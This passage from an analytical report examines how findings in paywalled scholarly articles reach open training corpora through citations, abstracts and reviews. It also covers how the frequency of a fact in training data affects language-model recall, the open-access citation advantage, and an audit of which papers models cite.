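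### How many paywalled articles reach open text

Hook estimates how much of the paywalled literature could become known this way, using two generous assumptions. Each article contains a single result that others can cite, and one citation in an open article is enough to pass it on. The data come from Dimensions, a commercial database of scholarly work, matched to Unpaywall in September 2026. They cover 124 million journal articles published between 1945 and 2025, of which 86.5 million count as subscription articles.

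| Subscription articles | Share |
|---|---|
| Cited by at least one open article | 44% |
| Cited only by other subscription articles | 14% |
| Never cited | 41% |

Overall, 61% of articles are either open or cited by an open article, rising to 79% for articles from 2020. Some articles are cited only by paywalled ones, so scholars use their results but open journals never mention them. The share of these articles fell from 20% for work from 1990 to 3% for work from 2020.

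The median time from a subscription article's publication to its first open citation has also fallen, from thirteen years for articles published in 1990 to seven for 2000, three for 2010 and one for 2020. The median time to a first citation of any kind stayed at one to two years. Hook attributes the decline to the growth of open publishing. Some of the latest drop may be an artefact, because articles from 2020 had less than seven years to collect citations, and a median covering only articles already cited would leave out those cited later. This hardly affects the 2010 figure, so most of the decline is probably real.

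Hook calls the result an optimistic upper bound, but that holds only for journal articles, because Hook doesn't count the theses, conference papers, news stories and blog posts that also report paywalled findings. The subscription group also includes about 12 million bronze articles, which a crawler may be able to collect directly.

Hook works for Digital Science, which owns Dimensions, and so has an interest in showing that citation data can explain what AI systems learn. But the code and result tables are public, so others can check the counts.

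More seriously, Hook doesn't break the results down by field or language. Physicists post preprints early, which produces early open citations, while historians cite many books, which the data exclude. If the only open article that cites a paywalled study is in Portuguese, an English-only corpus will contain neither.

### Restatements under open licences

A developer who accepts only permissive licences loses many restatements of paywalled findings but few of the findings themselves. Of all articles published in 2000, 45% were subscription articles that an open article had cited by the end of 2025, and 36% were subscription articles cited by at least one open article in the public domain or under CC BY. The developer would therefore still reach four fifths of the cited subscription articles. For each publication year from 2000 to 2020, that share was between about four fifths and nine tenths.

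The loss is larger for results that many open articles report. Of the subscription articles cited by at least ten open articles, only 48 to 60% were cited by ten or more under permissive licences. This developer's training data would therefore include a typical result about half as often, which could matter because repetition affects how well a model retains information.

### What citing sentences kept and lost

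Hook examined the citing sentences for only one paper, published by Smith and colleagues in 2000. In it, they reported the first composite material with both negative permittivity and negative permeability. Permittivity and permeability describe how a material responds to electric and magnetic fields. The paper is bronze, so anyone can read it. By the end of 2025, 2,066 open articles had cited it.

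A reader could learn from the earliest sentences citing the paper that the team had combined metal rings with wires, what this demonstrated, and that others disputed the interpretation. Those sentences omitted the frequency band, the exact geometry and everything in the figures. Later articles more often mentioned the paper only as one of a group.

Some sentences that cited the paper were wrong. Two articles from 2005 credited it with demonstrating negative refraction, in which a material bends waves the opposite way from ordinary materials, but a different paper reported that demonstration in 2001. D. R. Smith, the cited paper's first author, co-wrote one of the two articles, so unfamiliarity with the source cannot explain that article's mistake. A third article attributed the result to the wrong team.

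All three appeared in the *New Journal of Physics*, which also published eight of the first citing articles that Unpaywall records as CC BY. Of the 68 earliest open citing articles, 63 were arXiv copies with no licence. A corpus of only CC BY papers would therefore have excluded most of the detailed early accounts, and its earliest papers would probably have included these errors.

### How accurate restatements are

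Outright errors in restating sources lower Hook's estimate but don't overturn it. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) pooled 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 claims in medical texts against the references they cited. They found that 16.9% of the claims misrepresented the source to some degree and 8.0% did so seriously, with no improvement since the 1980s. If serious errors eliminated 8% of the subscription articles that have an open citation, Hook's 44% would fall to about 40%. The true loss should be smaller, because many articles have several open citations and one accurate account may be enough.

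Loss of detail is harder to measure. In *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025), Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens used software to compare 13 million citing sentences with the closest matching sentence in the cited paper. The software scored each pair from 1 (completely different information) to 5 (identical information). Most pairs scored around 3.5, between "somewhat similar" and "mostly the same". Using the closest match tends to overstate how faithful the citing sentence is.

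Sentences about paywalled papers scored only 0.024 points lower for accuracy than sentences about open ones. By comparison, biologists' sentences scored 0.245 points higher than physicists'. Paywalls therefore do little to reduce the accuracy of scholars' accounts, at least for the papers they cite.

Many citations don't report a result, which may be the larger weakness in Hook's model. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens kept only sentences that gave background information and ended with a reference to a single source. From about 42 million full-text papers, they obtained roughly one usable pair for every three papers. Their strict filter discarded many sentences that do report findings, but scholars often cite five papers at once for a general point, and a model learns almost nothing about any of the five from such a sentence.

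Errors also spread from one paper to the next. The researchers compared about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim, where one paper in each pair also cited an intermediary that had already described the claim. The papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 points lower, and they were less accurate when the intermediary was less accurate. If a model is trained on fifty accounts of a finding, the mistakes in them may therefore not cancel out, since some authors will have repeated one another's.

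Omitting a detail can make a limited finding seem to support a broader claim. A short letter from 1980 reported that addiction was rare among hospital inpatients treated with opioids. By 2017 more than 600 publications had cited it, and fewer than a fifth of them mentioned the hospital setting. The others made the letter look like evidence that doctors could safely prescribe opioids in general. A model that learned of the letter only from these citations would probably associate it with that broader claim.

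Sometimes a restated claim has no sound original source. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces claims about irrigation's role in food production and water use through thousands of documents to find citation chains that end in a source that either doesn't make the claim or makes it without citing anything for it. Open access to every document in such a chain would give a model more copies of the claim but no evidence for it.

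### Whose findings get restated

Restatement would reduce a skew in viewpoints if open articles reported both sides' paywalled papers equally often. In the minimum-wage example, view A has 420 paywalled papers and view B has 160. The table first applies Hook's rate of 44% to both sides, then uses unequal rates that average 44%. It counts a paper as present if it is open or if an open article reports its result.

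| Paywalled papers that open articles report | A papers present | B papers present | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 240 | 57% |
| 44% of each side's | 365 | 310 | 46% |
| 36% of A's and 65% of B's | 331 | 344 | 51% |

View B makes up 40% of the literature, so equal reporting would remove about two thirds of the skew. The last row shows what could happen if scholars mostly cited their own side. B's supporters write most of the open papers in this example, so they would give B's paywalled work more exposure.

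Studies of citation in medicine have produced mixed results on whether scholars prefer to cite findings that match their own. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* covers research on a chemical used in plastics. Studies that found harm were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that did not, which matches the average in a meta-analysis of several fields. But authors who had found harm showed no greater preference for such studies than other authors did.

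*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* maps the references in 51 follow-up studies of an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The operation's supporters cited one another heavily, but only two citations went to an article that questioned whether the operation worked. If that article were paywalled, a model trained on the open follow-up studies might hardly learn that anyone had doubted the operation.

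Who restates a paywalled argument affects how it is presented as well as how often it appears in open texts, because supporters may leave out objections and critics may leave out its strongest points. Heterodox economists cite mainstream economists far more than the reverse, so a model could learn a paywalled mainstream argument from both supporters and opponents, but a paywalled heterodox one almost entirely from supporters.

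If nobody cites a paywalled paper, its findings don't reach a corpus through open texts. A small school of thought whose members publish behind paywalls and whose opponents ignore it could be almost absent from the corpus, even if three quarters of all cited subscription articles have at least one citation in an open text.

### Abstracts

Publishers usually let people read a paper's abstract for free. The abstract restates the paper in its authors' own words, which avoids the problem of hostile or careless summaries.

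Abstracts add little text to the corpus described in *peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC) Dataset* (Soldaini and Lo, 2023). Its second version has 30.6 million records with only a title and abstract, averaging about 190 words each, and 8.2 million full papers, averaging about 4,400 words. The abstract records are 79% of the documents but 14% of the words.

How much abstracts correct a skew therefore depends on whether one counts conclusions or words. If the corpus in the minimum-wage example had an abstract for every paywalled paper, B would account for 40% of the conclusions, as in the literature. But its share of the words would fall only from 57% to 55%, so the model would still encounter far more of B's evidence and reasoning.

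Developers can no longer get all these abstracts from free catalogues. *More open abstracts?* (Kramer, 2024) compares OpenAlex with Crossref, where most publishers register their articles' DOIs. OpenAlex had abstracts for 83% of articles from 2022 to 2024, and Crossref had them for 52%. But OpenAlex removed Springer Nature's abstracts of closed articles in November 2022 and began removing Elsevier's two years later, which could affect up to 11.5 million abstracts. Kramer sees this as a sign that publishers increasingly treat abstracts as something to sell. Abstracts of open articles stayed in the catalogue, so the removals extend the gap in access from full texts to abstracts.

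Open abstracts are more complete in medicine than in other fields. Czuma (2026), in *Invisible to humans, visible to machines*, checked 4,000 open biomedical articles from 2024. Crossref had no abstract for any of the 360 published by Elsevier, but PubMed had abstracts for more than 99% of the whole sample. Sociologists and historians have no free index of comparable size. Abstract coverage is also lower at publishers that specialise in the humanities, and Kramer thinks this may be because less of what they publish has an abstract. According to *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025), 45.5% of works in the May 2024 version of OpenAlex lacked an English abstract, though some of these had one in another language and others were items such as tables of contents.

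Even the abstracts that remain can be defective. In *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues*, Kim, Holst and Ginis (2026) tested a language model against human judgements, then used it to check 10,000 English-language records, and found that about 12% were not valid abstracts. The rate was 20.5% for articles from before 2000 and 6.5% for those from 2020 to 2025, so older schools of thought are affected more. Some records contained only the last part of a PubMed abstract, which gave the conclusion without the patients, the treatment or the method, and so included almost nothing to show how well supported it was.

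### Reviews, encyclopedias and books

Review articles give each side more room than a single citing sentence does. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens found that sentences in reviews were slightly more faithful to the cited papers than those in ordinary journal articles. An open review can pass on the results and weaknesses of dozens of paywalled studies, but its balance depends on which studies the reviewers chose. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* points to evidence that biased citation shapes reviews' conclusions, and warns that ignoring one side can create a false consensus.

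Encyclopedias can convey arguments better than individual results. A specialist writing for the free Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy may spend several pages on a position that its defenders set out in paywalled books. Wikipedia editors are supposed to represent significant views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. This should limit one-sided summaries, although editors also seem to cite open papers more readily than paywalled ones.

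*Project Alexandria* (2025) proposes using language models to write such restatements, by extracting the facts in papers and publishing them as structured records without the original wording. Models given these records answered multiple-choice questions nearly as well as models given the original texts. The questions came from biology, physics, mathematics and computer science, where much of a paper's content can be stated as separate facts.

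A book-length argument is harder to compress. A historian might spend 300 pages showing from tax records, letters and court cases that colonial officials understood the harm a policy was doing. A sentence citing the book can report that conclusion, but not the body of evidence that makes it persuasive. A book review might summarise the main steps of the argument in a thousand words, but this helps only if the journal makes its reviews free to read. Hook's data exclude books, and no comparable count shows how many books' arguments reach open text. If scholars who mostly write books disagree with scholars who mostly write articles, a model could reproduce both sides' conclusions but only the article writers' reasons.

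## How repeated exposure becomes recall

A model often cannot reproduce a finding that appears only once in its training corpus. The more documents state a fact, the more likely a model is to answer a question about it correctly, though each additional document helps less than the last. The effect of making a paper open access therefore depends partly on how many other texts already report its findings.

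### The long tail

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) was among the first studies to compare models' answers with their training data at this scale. For each quiz question, such as one about the poet Dante's birthplace, software counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject (Dante) and the answer (Florence). BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when ten documents mentioned both and more than 55% when 10,000 did, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents.

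The count of matching documents is a crude measure. When the researchers read a sample of 300, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. People given the relevant text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, the team trained a smaller model twice, once on a web corpus and once on the same corpus without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the original corpus. On questions with few, the two models differed little, because the first had learned almost nothing from a handful of documents about an obscure fact and got most of those questions wrong too.

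Kandpal and colleagues also estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on rare facts. Newer models have done better than that estimate implied. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that the strongest had stored 95 to 98% of them.

A model can store a fact without being able to recall it. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it, and as recalled if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. Letting the model reason before it answered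 reduced that gap from 21 percentage points to 12.5.

A strong model may therefore contain an obscure finding but still not produce it when a user asks about the subject. The typical journal article is probably in a worse position than these facts, because developers make sure to include even seldom-visited Wikipedia pages in training data.

### Counting mentions in open training data

The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its Olmo models, so outsiders can count how often a name appears in it. For *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in 7.4 trillion tokens. They repeatedly asked two Olmo models which of two names was more popular, turned the answers into a ranking, and compared it with the ranking by number of mentions.

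A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Averaged over the five kinds of name, the correlation between the model's judgments and mentions in the training data was 0.74 for the model with 7 billion parameters and 0.80 for the one with 32 billion. Visits to each name's Wikipedia page had a correlation of 0.76 with mentions, so the larger model's judgments followed the training data slightly more closely than page visits did.

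These correlations look stronger than they would in an ordinary sample because the researchers kept only the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned names of each kind. Among the least-mentioned names alone, the larger model's correlation fell to 0.31, compared with 0.10 for page visits. Judging popularity also differs from recalling facts, since a model could treat a much-mentioned economist as important without being able to state any of that economist's arguments.

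How a text refers to something also affects how well a model learns about it. For *LMEnt* (2025), Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues labelled every mention of a person, place or thing in Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team", then trained small models on the text. The models answered 66% of questions correctly when the subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% of all questions. They learned facts better from passages that used explicit names. A citing sentence that names the economist and the policy should therefore teach a model more than one that credits "earlier work" and gives a reference number.

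### Books inside and outside Books3

The facts in most of these comparisons differ in more than their frequency. A cleaner test would give models the full text of some works, withhold comparable ones, and measure the difference in recall. This would be too expensive to do with commercial models, but *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) approximates it using Books3, a set of about 196,000 pirated books that the programmer Shawn Presser assembled for training language models.

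Researchers tested six models on 12,916 books, 6,349 of which were in Books3. From each book they took up to 100 short passages that contained exactly one name, hid the name, and asked the model to fill it in without telling it which book the passage came from. In one passage from the children's novel *The Lightning Thief*, somebody pulls his feet up onto a branch, and the model has to answer "Grover". People score 0% on similar tests, so a model that does well has probably learned from the book itself or from text that quotes it.

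Simply comparing books inside and outside Books3 would be misleading, because pirates may prefer books that people already discuss a lot online. Jia and Nagaraj therefore relied on an accident of how the collection came about. Presser took the books from a pirate library whose holdings were concentrated in certain years, with almost 14% of Books3 coming from 2013 and 2014 alone. A book's publication year therefore predicts whether it is in Books3. If the year has no other effect on how well models know a book, it can serve as an instrumental variable, meaning a source of variation in access that is unrelated to the book's fame or quality. The calculation has two stages:

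predicted inclusion = a + b × (share of all Books3 titles published in the same year)

score = c + d × (predicted inclusion)

The estimate of b was 7.7. If one year supplied one percentage point more of Books3 than another, its books were 7.7 percentage points more likely to be in the collection. The table gives d, the effect of access on the model's score, in percentage points.

| Model | Average score | Effect of inclusion in Books3 | Effect relative to average |
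|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | +2.8 points | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | +2.3 points | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | +1.3 points | 9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | +1.0 point | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | +1.1 points | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | +0.1 points | None detectable |

The estimates changed little when Jia and Nagaraj adjusted for each book's reviews and ratings. All six models are now old. The smallest showed no effect, which suggests that a model must reach a certain size before a single copy of a book measurably affects it.

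The effect was larger for little-known books, measured by their number of Goodreads reviews. Jia and Nagaraj argue that a model can learn about a famous book from quotations and summaries, but that an obscure book has few of these. For books with more than 1,000 reviews, the estimated effect was negative, which they call puzzling. The method may be unreliable for famous books. A classic from the 1950s was published in a year with few Books3 titles, but readers have quoted it for decades, so models could know it well from other sources.

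The comparison group has another weakness. The researchers needed the full text of every book to create the test, and they got it from LibGen, so any developer that trained on LibGen could also have used the books outside Books3. That would make access look less important than it is. It might help explain why Claude and the larger Llama model had higher average scores than the GPT models but gained less from Books3, since court records show that Anthropic and Meta both downloaded books from LibGen.

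The legal scholar Matthew Sag objects to the paper's description of these scores as "performance". He argues in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that filling in a hidden name measures memorisation and reveals almost nothing about whether a model can summarise or reason. The method can still test whether access leaves a trace, but the trace is narrow. About 70% of the books with a recorded genre were non-fiction, and a model could supply a name from a history book without having learned what the historian argued.

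In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without text from websites that opt out of AI crawling. Leaving out that text did not reduce the models' general knowledge, but leaving out major publishers lowered their performance in biomedicine. Specialist knowledge appears on far fewer other sites than general knowledge does.

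### A logarithmic example

BLOOM's recall rises roughly logarithmically, by about the same amount each time the number of documents is multiplied by ten. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) likewise treats learning as a curve, with recall depending on how often a model has seen a fact, rather than looking for a point at which the fact is learned. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar relationship for scholarly references. In a sample of 100 references, a model's accuracy in reproducing them rose with the logarithm of their citation count (a correlation of 0.75) and levelled off at around 1,100 citations.

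Suppose, then, that recall of a finding follows

recall = a + b × ln(n)

where n is the number of documents in the corpus that report it. Adding the paper's own full text changes the logarithm by ln((n + 1) / n). In BLOOM's results, b is about 4.3 percentage points, which gives the last column of the table.

| Restatements already in the corpus | Change in ln(n) from adding the full text | Change in recall |
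|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.4 points |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.1 points |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | Below 0.01 points |

Making a paper open access does about 20 times as much for recall when the paper already has two restatements as when it has 50. By this reasoning, open access should matter most for little-cited work. If a famous paper on minimum wages is behind a paywall, a model will still learn its main result from the hundreds of open papers that discuss it. But if only two open papers cite a Post-Keynesian article, its own text would be one of at most three sources on it in the corpus.

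The same formula estimates how much a skewed corpus should affect recall. If a camp's representation ratio is 1.5, recall of a typical finding from that camp would rise by about 1.8 percentage points, since ln(1.5) is 0.41. At a ratio of 1.15, the gain would be 0.6 points.

A newer and quite different dataset gives nearly the same answer. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 of the models, this formula fitted the scores best:

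quality = σ(1.48 × log10(P) + 0.46 × log10(S) − 5.19)

P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Where the curve is steepest, multiplying S by 1.5 raises quality by 0.02. Doubling the model's size has about the same effect as multiplying S by ten.

Both estimates indicate only the rough size of the effect, because neither comes from adding copies of the same argument to a corpus. Smith and colleagues could not access any of the models' training data, so they substituted the OpenAlex count, which includes paywalled works. Smith also co-founded the service that checked the references, although its verdicts matched those of human raters in 94% of cases. Still, both results suggest that moderate differences in open access have a weak effect on what a model can recall.

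### Where the example fails

The formula counts a full paper as one more document, the same as an article that cites it in a single sentence. This may be reasonable for the paper's main result, but articles that restate a result usually leave out the evidence. If 50 open articles report only a historian's conclusion, publishing the historian's own text openly raises the number of open documents with the archival evidence from zero to one. Open access could therefore matter a great deal for well-cited work too.

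Varied wording also matters. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares models trained on one repeated sentence with models trained on varied restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. The second group was much better at applying the fact or combining it with others. Fifty citing sentences by different authors should therefore help a model use a finding more than fifty copies of one abstract would, and a paper that explains its result in several ways may count as more than one document.

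Repeating identical text can eventually do harm. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), repetition improved results up to about 20 exposures, after which they fell sharply. With paraphrases, results kept improving until about 40 exposures, but only in models with at least 7 billion parameters. Mixing more unrelated text into each training step largely prevented the decline, so the decline may be less of a risk in ordinary pretraining than when a developer trains a model intensively on a small set of papers.

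The formula probably gives too high an estimate at the lowest counts. It is undefined when n is zero, so it cannot describe an uncited article. The 2022 models hardly benefited from a few documents, and *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that models that continued training on new text also learned little about rarely mentioned names and never learned some facts. For a small model, making an article with two citations open access might change nothing, and moderately cited work might benefit most.

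Larger models can recall more obscure work. The genuine papers that Llama 3.1 named had a median of 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the one with 405 billion. But even the largest model that Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

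Recall also depends on whether a model has practised answering similar requests. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes models trained on invented facts. When every fact appeared only as a plain statement, the models could not produce any of them in a list. When the developers wrote 5% of the facts in forms that request an answer, recall of the other facts, which still appeared only as statements, rose to 38%. When they wrote 20% this way, it rose to 74%. Adding paraphrased statements instead had almost no effect. If developers' practice questions mostly cover science and mathematics, models could have more trouble recalling an argument from sociology than one from physics, even when both appear equally often.

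A model may also absorb a finding without being able to identify its source. *EconCausal* (2025) tests whether models can predict the direction of effects that economists have reported, such as whether a policy raised or lowered employment. A side experiment tested whether 19 models could identify the papers behind 68 of these questions. Closed commercial models gave the correct title, journal and at least one author 22.7% of the time, while open models did so 0.6% of the time. Models that identified more papers were not consistently better at predicting the effects, so the number of papers a model can name is a poor measure of how much research it has absorbed.

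## Which papers models cite

Researchers now ask chatbots for references, so the papers a model names can influence what people read even when the model's account of a dispute is balanced. If most of those papers are open access, that does not by itself show that the model names them because it learned from free text. Twenty years ago, scholars who compared citation counts concluded that human authors cited open-access papers more often because they were free to read, but randomised trials later cast doubt on this.

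### Whether people cite open papers more

The open-access citation advantage is the extra citations, if any, that open papers receive over comparable paywalled ones. Early estimates were very large. Davis (2009), in *Studies on Access*, lists one study in which free conference papers in computer science averaged 336% more citations than print-only papers, and another in which free physics papers received 2.5 to 5.8 times as many citations as other physics papers.

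In those studies, nobody controlled which papers became free. A physicist with an important result has more reason to post it on arXiv, and a well-funded laboratory can more easily pay an APC. Open papers would then collect more citations even if nobody opened the free copies. Preprints also reach readers months before the journal version, which gives other authors more time to cite them. Davis and a colleague found that mathematics papers on arXiv received 35% more citations, and they attributed most of the difference to self-selection, meaning that authors tend to post their better work.

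Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues (2008), in *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations*, selected articles at random to make free, instead of letting authors choose. Of 1,619 articles that eleven physiology journals published in early 2007, they made 247 free on the publisher's site at once. The other 1,372 stayed behind the paywall for a year. In the first six months, people downloaded the full text of the free articles 89% more often. But by January 2008, 59% of the free articles had been cited, compared with 63% of the others. After adjustment for length, type of article and similar factors, the free articles had 5% fewer citations (95% confidence interval from 19% fewer to 10% more).

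The download figure excludes known web robots, which would have added another 83%. Software therefore collected much more text when access was free, but the researchers detected no effect on citations.

A year is a short time to collect citations, so Davis (2011) extended the trial in *Open access, readership, citations* to 36 journals in the sciences, social sciences and humanities and followed the articles for three years. According to Physics World's *Study queries open access benefits*, the 712 free articles again had more downloads than the 2,533 others but no more citations. Stevan Harnad, an information scientist at the University of Southampton, objected that the sample was too small and that studies confirming the citation advantage outnumbered the rest by eight to one.

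The number of studies is weak evidence if most of them share the same flaw, but the sample size is a fair concern. Davis and colleagues designed the first trial to detect differences of about 20%, so it could have missed a smaller one. The physiology journals also made every article free after a year, so readers had equal access to both groups of articles for most of the follow-up period.

Other attempts to avoid self-selection suggest that open access has a small effect on citations. Ottaviani (2016), in *The Post-Embargo Open Access Citation Advantage*, studied articles that became free when an embargo ended and found an advantage of up to 19%, with larger gains for better articles. Wu, Ning and Wang, in *The Open Access Paradox*, used agreements under which American universities pay for their authors to publish openly. Such an agreement makes a paper more likely to be open for reasons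 that have little to do with its quality, much as the year of publication affected whether a book was in Books3. The researchers estimate that paying for open access raises citations by 14% on average.

In *Self-Selected or Mandated, Open Access Increases Citation Impact for Higher Quality Research*, Gargouri, Hajjem and colleagues (2010), from Harnad's own group, compared papers that authors chose to put in a repository with papers that their institutions required them to put there. Both kinds had a citation advantage, which is hard to explain if authors' choices are the only cause.

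The size of the gap also depends on the field. Langham-Putrow, Bakker and Riegelman (2021) reviewed 134 studies in *Is the open access citation advantage real?*, and 64 of them confirmed an advantage. *Evaluating open access advantages for citations and altmetrics (2011–2021)* (2026) covers 33.3 million articles and reports no advantage that holds in every discipline. In library science, Lee and Shim (2026) found in *An empirical analysis of open access citation advantages* that open articles averaged slightly fewer citations than paywalled ones (17.9 against 18.8), although green open-access articles averaged 28.6.

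Extra human citations also help a model recall a paper, because each citation in an open text is another mention of it. But if 14% more documents mention a finding, the logarithmic formula fitted to BLOOM's results predicts that recall will rise by only about 0.6 percentage points.

### Readers without subscriptions

Davis suggested that free access failed to raise citations because most people who write for leading journals work at universities that already subscribe to them. If so, open access should matter more to people who write about research but have no subscription, probably including many of Wikipedia's volunteer editors.

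*Open Access Improves the Dissemination of Science* (Yang, Shoaib and colleagues, 2023) identified 1.5 million journal articles that the English Wikipedia cites, of which 44% were open. Because that share alone doesn't show whether open articles are more likely to be cited, the researchers matched 261,230 of the articles with an equal number that Wikipedia does not cite, from the same journals, years and fields. They also adjusted for each article's citation count and its journal's rank. After these adjustments, open articles were about 64.7% more likely to appear in Wikipedia, and the difference was greatest for recent and highly cited work.

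The researchers used logistic regression, which compares odds, so the figure probably means odds 1.65 times as high. If Wikipedia cited 5% of paywalled articles, it would cite about 8% of comparable open ones. Self-selection could still account for part of this difference. Articles in the same issue of a journal can differ greatly in public interest, and authors may try harder to make the ones with wider appeal open access.

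Wikipedia may be a more important route into a model than a paper's own text. Developers almost always train on Wikipedia, and its editors usually use explicit names, which help a model learn. An open paper could therefore influence a model more by gaining a sentence in Wikipedia than by gaining another reference in a journal.

Open papers also attract citations from a wider range of authors. Huang, Neylon and colleagues (2024), in *Open access research outputs receive more diverse citations*, examined 19 million works from 2010 to 2019 and 420 million citation links. One of their measures, the Gini-Simpson index, is the probability that two randomly chosen citations come from different groups:

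diversity = 1 − (p_1² + p_2² + … + p_k²)

where p_i is the share of citations from group i, such as a country. A paper with all its citations from the United States scores 0, and one with half from the United States and half from Brazil scores 0.5. Open works scored higher whether the researchers grouped citations by institution, country, region or field. The difference held for both highly cited and less cited works, and was larger for repository copies than for free copies on publishers' sites.

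The researchers report an association, which may not be causal. International teams, for example, may deposit more of their papers and also have readers in more countries. If free access does widen the range of citing authors, a corpus would contain more varied accounts of open papers, including some by people who disagree with them.

### Ten models and 69,557 references

The most direct evidence on models is Naser's (2026) audit, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. Naser asked ten commercial models, without web search, for references on 101 topics in four fields: structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedical research, and natural language processing (NLP) and AI. Naser used software to check all 69,557 references against Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and confirmed 40,529 as real. The last two columns of the table cover only the confirmed references.

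| Model | References not confirmed | Open share | Median citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 11.4% | 91.8% | 1,036 |
| GPT-5 nano | 23.3% | 90.0% | 1,133 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 85.8% | 668 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 86.5% | 630 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3% | 77.5% | 743 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 78.4% | 359 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 83.1% | 731 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 82.5% | 743 |
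| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 83.9% | 675 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 77.3% | 362 |

The open shares run from 77.3% to 91.8%. Naser compares them with a general rate of 50 to 55% and concludes that every model greatly over-represents open work. The more accurate models also cited more open papers (the correlation between the first two columns of figures is about −0.88). Naser suggests that accurate models may draw more heavily on the open literature because it is the densest scholarly text in their training data.

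The four fields seem to fit this explanation. Naser counted 26.6% of references in NLP and AI as fabricated, compared with 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate science and 50.1% in structural engineering. NLP researchers post their papers on arXiv, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. But four fields is a very small sample, and they differ in other ways. For instance, much of the work on language models is recent and cites the same few dozen famous papers.

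"Fabricated" is also too strong a word for many of these references. Each reference received a score out of 100 for how closely its title, authors and year matched a database record, and only those with 80 or more counted as real. Of the rest, 58% scored between 65 and 79. Naser had another model check 75 of these near-matches on the web, and 71 were genuine. If all the near-matches count as real, the overall fabrication rate falls from 41.7% to 17.4%. The differences between fields may therefore partly reflect how often models garble the title of a real paper.

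A more serious problem is that the open shares may depend largely on which papers Naser listed in some of the prompts. When models were asked for recent papers, 74.1% of the references went unconfirmed, and when they were asked for seminal papers, 55.0% did. Both figures are well above the overall 41.7%, so the total probably includes references from other prompts, most likely those in which the models chose five papers from a list that Naser supplied. If all of those choices were real, and the two kinds of open-ended request produced equal numbers of references, about 60% of the confirmed references would come from the lists, for which the audit gives no open share.

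This could also explain why the most accurate models seem to favour open papers most. The two GPT-5 models gave only about half as many references as the others. If they answered the list prompts normally but gave few references to open-ended requests, most of their references would come from the lists. That would lower their fabrication rates and bring their share of open papers closer to the share in the lists.

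In a control condition that instructed models not to cite anything, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal reference. Naser also concludes, based on this result, that models never cite papers unless asked, but it shows only that the models followed the instructions.

### Choosing a fair baseline

Even if the open shares do describe what models recall, comparing them with 50 to 55% would be unfair, because models do not pick papers at random from the whole literature. Half of the open-ended requests asked for advances from 2020 to 2025, and newer papers are more often open. A quarter of the topics were in NLP and AI, where most papers are free. The confirmed references also had median citation counts between 359 and 1,133, compared with 50 to 100 for their fields. Open papers tend to have more citations, for whatever reason, so a model that picked papers only by how well known they are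 would name more open papers than a random draw would.

Naser gives no source for the 50 to 55%, and other counts of the open share run from 37% for everything in OpenAlex to about 61% for articles from 2025. The choice of baseline matters a great deal. One way to measure a preference for open papers is the odds ratio:

odds ratio = [open share of cited papers / paywalled share of cited papers] / [open share of baseline / paywalled share of baseline]

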